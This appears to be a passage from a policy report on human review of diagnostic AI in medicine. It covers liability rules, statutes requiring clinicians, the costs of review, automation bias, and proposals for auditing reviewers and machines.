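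### What counts as meaningful review?

Froomkin and colleagues would leave courts to decide, case by case, what counts as "meaningful". This lets the standard adapt to different machines, but hospitals would have to staff their departments for years without knowing what the law required.

To counter the pressure on doctors to agree with an accurate machine, the three bioethics councils want to replace the human in the loop with what they call "Human-in-the-Reasoning", where the doctor has enough information to challenge the system's assumptions as well as its conclusion. The law could then hold a doctor responsible for missing a significant error in the machine's reasoning, as it would for missing one in a colleague's opinion.

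Berz describes what a doctor might need to see on the screen besides "malignancy risk: 0.72". The program could also show which features of the patient produced the estimate, how uncertain the estimate was, and whether the patient differed from those in the training data. These explanations give the doctor something to check, but Berger and colleagues' findings suggest they may help little unless doctors also learn afterwards whether they or the program were right.

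Aiersilan would build the doctor's review into the software. The doctor would see the patient's original data and the machine's ranked diagnoses, and would have to justify agreeing as well as disagreeing with the machine. The law would treat the doctor and the AI as a single responsible unit. Requiring reasons for agreement is a sensible way to discourage automatic sign-offs. But Aiersilan expects the combined judgment to be better than either alone, and experiments in which the machine was stronger have mostly found the opposite. A "unit" cannot pay damages, so a court would still have to decide how much each party owes.

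W. Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, doubts that doctors are well prepared to check AI. He gives the example of a program that detected pneumonia well at the hospital that developed it but failed elsewhere. It had learned to recognise features of the hospital's surroundings, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). A doctor who reviews one x-ray at a time would probably miss this flaw, but someone comparing results across hospitals might notice it. Price recommends giving reviewers clear, limited tasks for now. Eventually, he wants AI to be tested so that it can work without constant supervision, with experts auditing random samples.

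### Better machines produce fewer corrections

Compulsory review is partly meant to supply training data, and the most useful examples are cases where the machine was wrong and the doctor was right. Reviewers will probably find fewer of these cases as machines improve, because errors will be rarer and harder to spot.

Suppose doctors review 1,000,000 cases:

| Machine's error rate | Errors | Share that doctors catch | Useful corrections |
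|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 1 in 5 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in 20 | 50 |

If the machine's error rate falls from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, doctors catch 90 per cent fewer errors from the same number of reviews. Even if they still caught one error in five, the number caught would fall to 2,000. Froomkin and colleagues foresaw this problem, but say only that their rule "probably gives as much hope as any".

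The corrections would also be harder to pick out. Suppose the reviewers wrongly overturn 1 in 100 of the machine's correct diagnoses. If the machine's error rate is 5 per cent, they make 10,000 correct overrides and 9,500 wrong ones. If it is 1 per cent, they make 1,000 correct overrides and 9,900 wrong ones, so only about one in eleven is correct. Froomkin and colleagues point out that wrong overrides do not help train the machine, though they may help teach medical students. A developer who used all the overrides as labels, without checking them against biopsies or later outcomes, would train the program mostly on mistakes.

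Besides producing corrections, a million reviews give doctors a great deal of practice, at least if they form their own opinion first, and a health system will need their diagnostic skill when it buys a new kind of scanner. Reviewers may also notice if the machine suddenly gets worse. If its error rate rose from 1 to 5 per cent and they began to catch one error in five instead of one in ten, corrections would increase from 1,000 to 10,000 per million cases.

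But a health system could notice such a jump by reviewing a random sample of cases. In a sample of 50,000, corrections would rise from about 50 to about 500, and the review would take a twentieth of the work of checking every case. The case for compulsory review therefore depends mainly on how much practice doctors need and on whether they improve each patient's diagnosis.

### What would the reviews cost?

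The average American radiologist earns $571,000 a year, which is $4.76 a minute at 2,000 working hours a year, or roughly $5 with a small allowance for other costs. If a review takes three minutes, it costs about $15. A million reviews would then cost about $15 million and take 50,000 hours, the work of 25 full-time radiologists.

To be generous to the doctors, suppose that they wrongly overturn only 1 in 2,000 of the machine's correct diagnoses:

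| | Machine wrong in 5% of cases | Machine wrong in 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct diagnoses overturned | 475 | 495 |
| Extra correct diagnoses | 9,525 | 505 |
| Cost per extra correct diagnosis | about $1,600 | about $29,700 |

About 1,600 dollars is cheap for catching a cancer that doctors can still cure. Even 29,700 dollars may be worth paying for that, but not for finding a harmless cyst. The estimate depends heavily on how often doctors overturn the machine's correct answers. If they overturned 1 in 100, as in the earlier example, each extra correct diagnosis would cost 30,000 dollars with the less accurate machine. With the more accurate machine, the health system would spend 15 million dollars and end up with 8,900 fewer correct diagnoses.

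The cost also depends on how long each review takes. Doctors in Goh and colleagues' experiment spent nearly nine minutes on each difficult written case, and reviews of that length would triple the cost. A 30-second glance would cost $2.50, but it would probably catch fewer errors and might not count as meaningful review.

Compulsory review is also an expensive way to get training data. With the more accurate machine, each useful correction costs 15,000 dollars, whereas having three experts spend two minutes each labelling a scan would cost 30 dollars. The two are not equivalent, since the machine would already read most of the labelled scans correctly. For a new scanner, though, developers need ordinary labels, and a health system could buy 500 of them for the price of one correction.

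### Why the wish to save money would survive

Legal reform changes who pays when a diagnosis goes wrong, but a doctor still costs more per case than a program. Froomkin and colleagues therefore conclude that a workable solution must address financial incentives as well as legal ones. Even if malpractice law did not require hospitals to rely on AI, insurers could demand that they do so wherever the law allowed, because AI is cheaper.

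The locality rule and both exceptions leave hospitals free to respond to that pressure. Requiring a doctor makes a machine-only diagnosis legally risky, but the risk may be smaller than the saving. Take a hospital that reads 100,000 scans a year and could save 1.5 million dollars by dropping its reviews. Suppose that, of the patients whose misdiagnosis a reviewer would have caught, one in 50 wins or settles a lawsuit for 250,000 dollars:

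| | Machine wrong in 5% of scans | Machine wrong in 1% of scans |
|---|---|---|
| Errors a reviewer would have caught | 1,000 | 100 |
| Successful lawsuits | 20 | 2 |
| Damages | $5 million | $0.5 million |
| Saving from dropping reviews | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |

The hospital has a good reason to keep its doctors if it uses the less accurate machine, but with the more accurate one it would save a million dollars a year by breaking the rule, unless lawsuits also damaged its reputation or its insurer refused to cover it.

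A patient would also have difficulty proving causation. If reviewers catch only one error in ten, the hospital can reply that a doctor would probably have missed her cancer too. She would need evidence that hers was one of the easier errors to catch. In a state that compensates patients for a lost chance, she might recover a tenth of her loss. The rule would be hardest to enforce when the machine was very good, which is also when hospitals would be most tempted to drop the doctor.

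A hospital could also obey the rule as cheaply as possible. If an insurer paid only enough for 30 seconds of a radiologist's time, the hospital could have a doctor review every case and still save most of the money. It would be betting that few patients would sue over the quality of the review.

Payment can distort a well-meant rule in other ways. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability*, which mainly concerns liability for discrimination rather than malpractice, models doctors who care about their patients but also earn money by using AI. In this model, requiring AI to be equally accurate for two groups can leave both worse off, partly because the payments encourage doctors to use AI inappropriately. The paper suggests that lawmakers may need to combine liability with payment changes, guidelines on use, or monitoring.

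### Sharing the liability

Later proposals focus more on dividing liability among doctors, hospitals and manufacturers. Many doctors would welcome this. Medical Economics (2025) describes focus groups with 18 American and European surgeons, who generally accepted that final responsibility was theirs. Some thought others should share it if the surgeon had followed the AI's instructions properly, but most doubted that manufacturers would bear much liability unless the machine was clearly defective.

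Stanford HAI, a research institute, analysed 51 cases of physical injury involving software or AI and found that traditional rules make it difficult to hold developers liable. Hospitals' contracts with software companies can also set in advance who pays if a patient sues, for example through an indemnity, in which one side promises to cover the other's losses.

Two American proposals would make AI developers easier to sue, according to Baker Donelson's *AI Governance in Health Care*. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025, would allow federal lawsuits against developers for defective design, failure to warn and breach of an express warranty. A March 2026 draft, the Trump America AI Act, would also give developers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm. A hospital that substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it could count as a developer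 too. If the hospital and the original developer both contributed to an injury, the patient could collect the full amount from either (joint and several liability).

In the European Union, manufacturers already face strict liability for defective products. The European Commission published a separate proposal on liability for AI in 2022 but withdrew it in October 2025. The three bioethics councils warn that making doctors strictly liable as well could discourage them from using AI. They also want the law to ensure that relying on AI does not give doctors immunity in practice.

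Shared liability is fairer to a doctor who could not have spotted the machine's error, but it may increase the pressure to agree with the machine. Suppose a missed tumour leads to damages of 300,000 dollars. If the machine missed it and the doctor agreed, a court might split the damages equally among the doctor, the hospital and the manufacturer, so the doctor would owe 100,000 dollars. If the machine found the tumour and the doctor overrode it, the manufacturer would owe nothing, and the doctor and hospital would owe 150,000 dollars each. A legislature that made manufacturers share the damages would therefore have a stronger reason to protect doctors who override the machine carefully.

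Making manufacturers share liability for diagnostic errors may not keep doctors in their jobs. A hospital that relied on the machine alone would pay only part of the damages, which would make dropping the doctor cheaper. But a manufacturer that expected to pay for errors might keep doctors involved by requiring in its contracts that one check every diagnosis, though perhaps mainly so that they could share the blame.

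Dividing liability also requires good records. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan, 2026) models an AI that acts as the doctor. If the medical record makes it possible to distinguish the AI's errors from the patient's failure to follow advice and the natural course of the disease, strong liability for the AI's errors works well. If not, the best rule might be a safe harbour, shared fault or even no liability, depending on the circumstances. Chan adds that developers can design the record, so a company might shape the evidence that courts later use against it. With a doctor involved, the record would also have to show what the doctor saw and when, which is a good reason for lawmakers to specify its contents.

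British policy is still unsettled. Commissioners regarded unclear liability as a significant obstacle to adopting AI in healthcare, according to the minutes of a National AI Commission meeting. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the commission has since recommended sharing responsibility. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published its recommendations on 10 September, and the government will respond separately.

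In *Medical AI, Civil Recourse Theory, and No-Fault Compensation*, Sie argues that malpractice law exists to redress wrongs, so a patient injured by AI has no proper claim under it if nobody breached a duty. Sie would instead pay such patients through a compensation programme, regardless of fault. This would spare them the difficulty of proving what went wrong, but by itself it would give hospitals no reason to keep a doctor involved. The programme could charge higher contributions to hospitals that diagnose without a doctor, though it would then work much like a tax on machine diagnosis.

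## Which laws and professional rules require a clinician, and what do they achieve?

A malpractice rule takes effect only after a patient has been harmed, and a hospital may find that occasional lawsuits cost less than paying a doctor to review diagnoses. Statutes and professional rules can require a clinician in advance. Some allow only a qualified person to make the diagnosis. Others require someone to review the machine's output or to be able to override it, and the weakest only make someone responsible for the result. Most of these rules ensure that someone signs off on the diagnosis, but not that they review it carefully. The American rules on mammography do more to ensure careful review, because they also require regular practice and a yearly audit.

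### Reserving the diagnosis for a person

US federal rules dating back to the Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992 require a qualified physician to interpret every mammogram. The latest amendments took effect in September 2024. A program may mark suspicious areas or offer an opinion, but the report must name the physician who interpreted the images. That physician must have interpreted at least 960 mammograms in the previous two years. The clinic must also follow up every woman whose mammogram looked suspicious, compare any biopsy results with the report, and review each physician's results at least once a year.

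These extra duties address the worry about lost skill, but they are not very strict. The American minimum works out at 480 mammograms a year, whereas the NHS expects its readers to do 5,000. If a service read 100,000 mammograms a year and the law let a machine clear 70 per cent of them alone, the remaining 30,000 would be enough for 62 physicians to meet the American minimum, but only six to meet the British one. The required follow-up also concentrates on suspicious scans, so it is better at revealing false alarms than missed cancers.

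In the UK, regulations from 2017 on medical uses of radiation require employers to ensure that every exposure has a recorded clinical evaluation, carried out by a trained person the employer has authorised. On the natural reading, a program can't do this alone, but the person need not be a doctor, and radiographers already report many scans. The regulations exist to protect patients from radiation, so they cover x-rays, CT and mammograms but not MRI or ultrasound. They therefore don't stop a hospital from having a program report MRI scans alone, though other laws might.

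China has some of the most explicit limits on medical AI. Its 2017 standards for AI-assisted diagnosis leave the final diagnosis to a qualified doctor. Its 2022 rules on online medical care forbid AI software from replacing the doctor and ban automatically generated prescriptions. But a doctor who accepts all of the software's suggestions could still comply with the rule on diagnosis.

### Requiring a review

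Since September 2025, Texas has allowed health care practitioners to use AI for diagnosis if they act within their licence and review all records created with AI. The review must meet the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. Because the duty concerns the record, a doctor might satisfy it by checking that the note is complete and accurate, without thinking through the diagnosis again.

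Illinois went further for psychotherapy in 2025. Licensed therapists there may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy with clients, and they must review and approve any treatment plan AI drafts. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

Several states also require a person to take part in insurance decisions. According to Pierce's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*, a 2025 Texas law forbids insurers to use AI to "make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination". A qualified human must make any decision that care is unnecessary, inappropriate or experimental, and the state's insurance department may audit how insurers use AI. The law restricts only refusals, so insurers may still approve care automatically.

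A one-sided rule would be much less useful in cancer screening. An insurer's harmful mistakes are mostly refusals, so the law requires a human only for those. In screening, the most dangerous mistakes are missed cancers, which are among the scans the machine clears. On the British figures, Google's program would flag about 650 of 10,000 women and clear the other 9,350, of whom 79 have cancer. Requiring a radiologist only for the flagged scans would take little work but catch none of those 79 cancers, while requiring one for the cleared scans would save hardly any work.

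Insurance also shows how little a review requirement can achieve. ProPublica reported in 2023 that, over two months, doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims that a computer system had flagged, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. If the account is right, hardly any of the patients got a medical judgment, even though a doctor took part in every refusal.

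### Requiring the power to override

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, including much diagnostic software, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and "disregard, override or reverse the output". A separate article requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply to AI in medical devices from August 2027, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to August 2028.

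The article does not require anyone to look at each case and allows a human on the loop instead. For one use, identifying people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, the Act requires at least two people to check each case. European legislators had this stricter model available but did not apply it to diagnosis.

American law uses the doctor's power to disagree to help decide which software is regulated as a medical device. A 2016 statute exempts some decision-support software if the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations and need not "rely primarily on" them. Programs that analyse medical images do not qualify. Software that gave a single recommendation normally fell outside the exemption too. In January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced in guidance that it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if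 only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

Here the doctor's review replaces the FDA's. A company can sell the software without proving to the agency that it works, on the theory that doctors will notice when it doesn't. But a doctor who sees one recommendation instead of several has less to compare it with.

### Making someone responsible

Rules that only assign responsibility require the least of the reviewer. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) represents 69 boards that license and discipline American doctors, according to Sherman (2026) in *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026*. Under the FSMB's 2024 guidance, doctors who choose to use AI accept responsibility for responding properly to the AI's recommendations, but they can largely decide how to check them.

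This gives a patient a doctor to complain about, and a board can take away that doctor's licence. A board has much less power over a company that provides care without a doctor. The 2024 guidance therefore also asked boards to review the legal definition of the practice of medicine, so that they can oversee those who provide care, "human or otherwise", in the words of a JD Supra summary. Even then, a board's objection may not stop a state from using AI. Utah's medical licensing board called for the state to suspend a pilot of AI prescription renewals, but the state's AI office went ahead, according to Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026).

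| Rule | What a person must do | Could a quick sign-off comply? |
|---|---|---|
| US mammography rules | Interpret every scan | Perhaps, but the physician must keep in practice and the clinic must audit results |
| UK radiation regulations | Record an evaluation of every exposure | Probably |
| Texas law on diagnosis | Review records created with AI | Possibly |
| EU AI Act | Oversee the system and be able to override it | No sign-off on each case is necessary |
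| US exemption for decision support | Be able to check the basis for the advice | No sign-off on each case is necessary |
| FSMB guidance of 2024 | Accept responsibility for the response | Possibly |

A hospital can also change what a rule means in practice by how it sets up the software. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose five levels of autonomy: information, advice, actions that a human confirms, limited actions that the system takes alone, and adaptive long-term management. They classify each task in its workflow rather than the product as a whole. The same program might only advise on a diagnosis in one hospital but prepare a biopsy order in another.

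Liu and Liu want explicit, informed authorisation for each particular patient from the point where software prepares an order that needs only confirmation. This is stricter than a general right to override, which lets an order through if a busy doctor does nothing. An order that needs authorisation doesn't take effect until the doctor approves it, although that may still take only a click.

### What the medical profession wants

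At its annual meeting in June 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted several policies that treat AI as an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker. In a resolution on clinical AI, delegates told the association's leaders to seek laws requiring AI to work within a doctor-led team and "at the direction of the treating physician", according to *AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine* (2026). The resolution also calls for the tools to have auditable data on safety and efficacy. Pierce explains that the idea came from the Texas Medical Association, which opposes AI as an independent means of diagnosing or prescribing.

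The AMA also wants the programs that insurers use to review care to be audited every year, and again whenever the model, its training data or the clinical guidelines change significantly. This demand is more precise than anything in the AMA's general language about oversight, and legislators could apply it to diagnostic programs.

By autumn the dispute had become political. On 29 September Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, said AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". In the same week the consultancy McKinsey estimated that AI can already perform 16 to 22 per cent of American outpatient care (Landi, 2026, *RFK Jr.'s AI claims spark physician backlash*). On 1 October six doctors' organisations, including the AMA, jointly issued the *Statement from leading physician organizations on the role of augmented intelligence* (American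 College of Physicians, 2026). Doctors' organisations often say "augmented" rather than "artificial" to stress that the technology should assist people.

The AMA's later positions are harder to reconcile. Bruce (2026), in *AMA*, reports that in October it published a framework under which AI that acts by itself must earn clinical authority through evidence. In November the AMA distinguished AI as a supporting tool from the practice of medicine, and an AMA article on the new policy is titled "Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI". The two positions are compatible if good evidence can justify letting a machine do particular tasks while a doctor remains in charge. But then no amount of evidence would let a machine practise alone, so the November policy must rest on something other than accuracy.

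The World Medical Association, a federation of national medical associations, took a similar position in October 2025, calling it "physician in the loop". Neither body can bind a hospital, but their policies matter because legislators listen to them and courts look to professional opinion when they set the standard of care.

State medical boards have more direct power. In May 2026 the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) set up a workgroup to draft recommendations or model guidelines, particularly for AI that performs clinical functions with little or no direct supervision by a doctor (FSMB, *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup*, 2026). Its remit includes practitioners' qualifications and oversight duties, documentation, and the standard of care for the tools themselves. In December the federation called for tighter oversight of AI that delivers medical services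 such as diagnosing a condition or renewing a prescription (Landi, *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI*, 2026). The recommendations take effect only where state boards adopt them.

### The profession's financial interest

Doctors benefit from rules that require their involvement. A law requiring a radiologist for every scan, for example, protects a well-paid job whether or not the radiologist improves the diagnosis. Some proposals at the June meeting read like a defence of professional territory. One proposed resolution in the AMA (2026) handbook was titled "Prohibiting the Independent Practice of Medicine by Artificial Intelligence", and another dealt with AI's "scope of practice", the usual term for the work that members of a health profession may do.

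The profession answers that it is protecting patients. John Whyte of the AMA asked Axios whether anyone with chest pain would really want a language model to treat them in an emergency department. Philip Bernard, who chairs the Texas Medical Association's committee on AI, told Pierce that replacing doctors' decisions with AI would break down the relationship between patient and physician.

Whyte's question is about emergency treatment, where somebody has to examine the patient and act, so it has little bearing on whether a radiologist must countersign a normal mammogram. Bernard's argument is convincing for family doctors but weak for radiologists, whom most patients never meet.

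An interested party can still be right, and those who want to remove doctors may also have money at stake, as the Khoslas do. One test of a proposed safeguard is whether it would still make sense if someone other than a doctor carried it out. Audits after a change of model would pass, because any competent statistician could run them, and so would a duty to disclose the evidence behind a program. A requirement that every tool work under the treating physician's direction would need separate evidence that physicians direct the tools better than, say, specially trained radiographers.

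### The case against relying on the clinician

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, *BMJ*, 2026) argues that such rules shift responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, and that patients can't rely on the doctor as a failsafe. In its example, an endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid with ultrasound and sees a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If the doctor accepts the warning, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. A doctor who rejects it must document the reasons, reassure the patient and justify doing nothing, and faces a lawsuit if the tool turns out to be right.

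A right to override the tool does not change the doctor's incentives, which here differ from the patient's interests. Suppose the tool flags 50 nodules that doctors consider harmless, and 5 of them are cancers. Doctors who accept every warning cause 45 needless biopsies but are unlikely to be sued for any of them, while those who reject every warning delay five diagnoses, each of which could lead to a lawsuit. Many small thyroid cancers never cause harm, so the extra biopsies may do more damage than the delays.

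Toro-Tobon and colleagues also object that the same safeguard, review by a clinician, has to cover very different products. Regulators examine diagnostic programs in radiology as medical devices. Hospitals often develop their own programs for predicting risk in emergency departments, and general-purpose language models are used in primary care. Both are often unregulated. Yet the FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve the output. A doctor who uses an unregulated tool is therefore expected to do the same review as one who uses a tested device, with much less reason to trust the output.

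According to Price, a national regulator or accreditation body can check whether a system works in general, and a hospital can check whether it works on its own equipment and patients. The clinician can then judge whether it suits the particular patient. Much of the first two jobs now falls to clinicians, who are badly placed to do them. Price adds that because clinicians vary, a program might pass a test with expert reviewers but fail with the tired or inexperienced clinicians who will use it. Regulators should therefore set standards that allow for this difference.

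These criticisms are strongest when a doctor's review replaces testing of the program, as under the American exemption for decision support, and weaker when it is added to a program that has already passed proper tests. A check that catches 30 per cent of errors is a poor failsafe but may still be worth having if it doesn't turn too many correct answers into wrong ones.

They also lead to a different conclusion from *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*. Emanuel and colleagues want to remove the doctor because they expect the machine to be better. Toro-Tobon and colleagues worry about machines that aren't good enough and doctors who can't protect patients from them. Their argument supports stronger duties for developers and hospitals, but gives no reason to let a machine practise alone.

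### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of people who nominally supervise an automated system. In Elish's account, the supervisor takes the blame for an accident they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

A 2018 accident in Arizona fits the description. A self-driving test car belonging to Uber struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Its sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but the software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

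The driver was at fault. But people who watch a machine that nearly always works tend to stop paying attention, and a company that relies on their attention can foresee this. The same is true of radiologists who must approve hundreds of scans a day. The radiologist signs the report, but the hospital sets the caseload and the manufacturer designs the display.

A crumple zone forms when a doctor has more responsibility than control, so rules that only assign responsibility make the problem worse. A legislature can reduce the doctor's liability for errors that no reasonable reviewer would have caught, or it can give the doctor more control, such as the right to refuse cases beyond the number anyone can review properly.

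### Why pilots are still in the cockpit

Airlines have combined automation with compulsory human control for decades. Under American aviation rules, the pilot in command "is directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to" the operation of the aircraft. Froomkin and colleagues use the pilot as a model for the reviewing doctor, but that rule is only a small part of what makes a pilot's control effective. Other rules require at least two pilots on an airline flight and limit how many hours each may fly. Pilots must also have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days and pass regular checks, many of them in simulators that reproduce rare failures. Recorders preserve what the crew and the aircraft did.

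The AI rules for doctors copy the sentence about responsibility but leave out most of the other requirements. None of the AI laws in Texas, Illinois or the EU sets a maximum caseload or requires reviewers to take a test.

If two pilots together cost an airline 600 dollars an hour, each of 150 passengers on a two-hour flight pays 8 dollars for them, compared with about 15 dollars for a three-minute review by a radiologist. Cost is therefore not the main difference between the two. Passengers pay without complaint, partly because nobody offers them a cheaper flight without a pilot.

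A more important difference is how the machines fail. An autopilot that can no longer cope usually disconnects and sounds an alarm, so the crew know to take over. A diagnostic program that misses a tumour produces a normal report like any other, so the radiologist has to find the failure without an alarm. Even a clear warning does not always help. When ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot disconnected, the crew misjudged the situation, and all 228 people on board died. Elish uses this crash as an example of a moral crumple zone, because much of the blame fell on pilots whom automation had left with little practice at flying by hand.

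Unlike doctors, pilots also share the danger with the people in their care. An approach modelled on aviation would therefore need closer checks on doctors' reviews than aviation has on pilots.

### How to tell whether a review is real

American laboratories offer a closer precedent than airlines. In the 1980s newspapers reported that overworked technicians were missing cervical cancers on smear tests, and Congress tightened the law in 1988. A person may now examine no more than 100 slides in 24 hours. A slide counts as half towards this limit if the technician looks only at the areas a machine has picked out. Laboratories must re-examine at least a tenth of the negative cases, and everyone who reads the slides must regularly take a test on slides with known answers.

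Caseload limits like this one are easy to check and hard to evade. A limit of 100 cases in an eight-hour day allows 4.8 minutes per case, which would cost about $24 at a radiologist's pay. A legislature would need different limits for different kinds of scan, since a chest x-ray takes less time to read than a whole-body CT scan.

*Time per case* is less reliable. Software can record how long an image stays on the screen, but a doctor can leave it open while doing something else, so a long time is weak evidence of review. A very short time is good evidence that no review took place, as in the report about Cigna.

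*Override records* are necessary but easy to misread. Suppose three doctors each review 10,000 diagnoses from a machine that is right 99 per cent of the time:

| | Errors corrected | Correct diagnoses overturned | Overrides | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer | 30 of 100 | 10 of 9,900 | 40 | 20 more correct |
| Reviewer who overrides at random | 0 | 40 of 9,900 | 40 | 40 fewer correct |
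| Reviewer who always agrees | 0 | 0 | 0 | No change |

A regulator could count how often each doctor overrides the machine. This would identify doctors who always agree with it, but would not distinguish the best reviewers from the worst. A quota of overrides would be harmful, because doctors could meet it by changing diagnoses at random. The hospital has to use biopsies or later events to find out which overrides were right.

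*Planted test errors* directly measure whether a doctor would catch a mistake. Airport security already uses this method. Software adds pictures of weapons to x-rays of real bags and tells screeners immediately afterwards whether they spotted them. A hospital could slip in old scans with a wrong diagnosis attached, and reveal the test before anything reached a patient's record. If it planted 100 errors a year, the careful reviewer above would catch about 30 and the other two almost none. The test would take about five hours of the doctor's time and measure the share of errors caught to within about 10 percentage points.

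Planted errors may also help reviewers stay alert by making mistakes less rare, and doctors learn immediately whether they were right, which they seldom do in ordinary work. Planted errors do not measure how often a doctor changes a correct diagnosis to a wrong one, so a hospital would still need the override records.

*Training* is the easiest requirement to write and the least convincing on its own. The doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial had taken a 20-hour course and still followed bad advice. Under the AMA's June policy on AI in medical records, training is only "highly recommended" (*With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*). Regulators could instead require doctors to pass a test with planted errors, however they prepared for it.

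A hospital that chose which errors to plant would have an incentive to choose obvious ones. An outside body should therefore select them, preferably from real mistakes exposed by a biopsy or a later cancer, and replace them whenever the manufacturer changes the program. Liu and Liu propose withdrawing some of a system's authority when the conditions that support it fail, and repeated misses of planted errors by reviewers might count as such a failure. But if well-trained doctors with enough time still missed most of the planted errors, and the machine alone remained more accurate than the doctors, restricting the machine would hurt patients. The regulator would then do better to stop counting the review as a safeguard and spend the money on checking the machine.

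## Could a permanent corps of specialists train and check the machines?

If having doctors review every case no longer improves diagnoses, a health system could instead employ a much smaller group of specialists to check the machines. Froomkin and colleagues found this idea attractive, although they preferred compulsory review. In their version, a tax on diagnostic AI would pay for a corps of expert radiologists, either at the US National Institutes of Health or spread among teaching hospitals. Its members would monitor the machines' accuracy, create training data, do research on reading scans, and respond to medical emergencies, such as a new disease that the machines haven't learned to recognise.

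By a rough estimate, several hundred radiologists could audit the main uses of imaging AI in the US for much less than the cost of reviewing every scan. AI companies already hire doctors to do some of this work, but they rely on hospitals to keep those doctors skilled. The harder problems are how to audit a machine that is more accurate than its auditors, and how to protect a public body's budget for decades.

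### Taxes and subsidies

A factory that pollutes a river harms people downstream but does not pay for the damage. A Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, charges the factory for that damage, so it pollutes only when its product is worth more than the harm. A Pigouvian subsidy pays for an activity that benefits other people, such as the routine work that keeps radiologists skilled. A government could tax machine readings, subsidise human ones, or use the tax to fund the subsidy.

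To set the right rate, the government would have to know what the lost skill is worth, which Froomkin and colleagues consider nearly impossible to measure. A tax that kept doctors competitive would also be large. If a program reads a scan for $2 and a radiologist for $15, a hospital that looks only at price will use the program unless the tax exceeds $13. Medicare's fee-for-service patients had about 123 million scans in 2022, according to the trade site Diagnostic Imaging. A $13 tax on each would total about $1.6 billion.

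Froomkin and colleagues object that if such a tax worked, hospitals would go back to radiologists, some patients would get less accurate diagnoses, and patients would face higher costs. A subsidy from general taxation would hurt patients less directly, but it would still have to support the whole profession.

A tax that funds a corps only has to raise a fixed sum, so the government needs to know only what the corps costs. The tax can be too small to affect whether a hospital has a person or a program read its scans. The law must still define what it taxes, and critics of "robot taxes" point out that nobody agrees on what a robot is. Froomkin and colleagues think this criticism applies almost as well to AI. A small charge on every scan, whether a person or a program reads it, would avoid the need to define either.

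### How large would the corps be?

Suppose a program has been right on 95 per cent of scans, and the corps wants to know whether its accuracy has fallen to 93 per cent. Members read a random sample of scans and compare their answers with the program's. The sample has to be large, because a program whose accuracy had not changed could easily get 93 out of 100 right by bad luck. The standard formula gives

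*n* = [(1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05) + 0.84 × √(0.93 × 0.07)) / 0.02]² ≈ 1,030 cases

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alert to 5 per cent, the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real fall, and the 0.02 is the size of that fall.

An average full-time American radiologist read 13,900 examinations in 2003, according to AuntMinnie's *Rad workload shows double-digit increase*, so one audit would take about four weeks. The total depends on how many findings the corps checks (such as a bleed on a head scan), for how many groups of patients, and how often:

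| | Narrow plan | Middle plan | Broad plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings | 20 | 100 | 200 |
| Patient groups | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| Audits a year | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| Readings a year | 165,000 | 2.06 million | 24.7 million |
| Full-time readers | 12 | 148 | 1,778 |

Under the middle plan, the corps needs about 600 people if two members read each scan and everyone spends half their time on labelling, research and teaching. That is 1.6 per cent of the 38,306 American radiologists in practice in 2022 (Radiology Business, *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth*). At the average radiologist's pay, they would cost about $340 million a year. To cover that, a charge on those Medicare scans alone would have to be about $2.80 each, compared with $15 for a three-minute review of each one.

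These figures rest on several assumptions:

- The corps knows the starting accuracy of 95 per cent exactly. If it had to estimate that figure from an earlier sample, it would need about 2,200 cases in each of the two samples.
- Each scan serves for one finding. In practice one chest x-ray could test a program on several, which would save work.
- Competing programs for the same finding all run on the same sample.
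- The scans are a random sample of each group's scans, and the program's errors are unrelated to one another.
- Members read as many scans a year as radiologists did in 2003. Imaging volumes have grown since, by about 31 per cent between 2018 and early 2025 according to Radiology Business' *Imaging volumes continue rising*, but scans have also become more complex.
- The corps' own reading is always correct.

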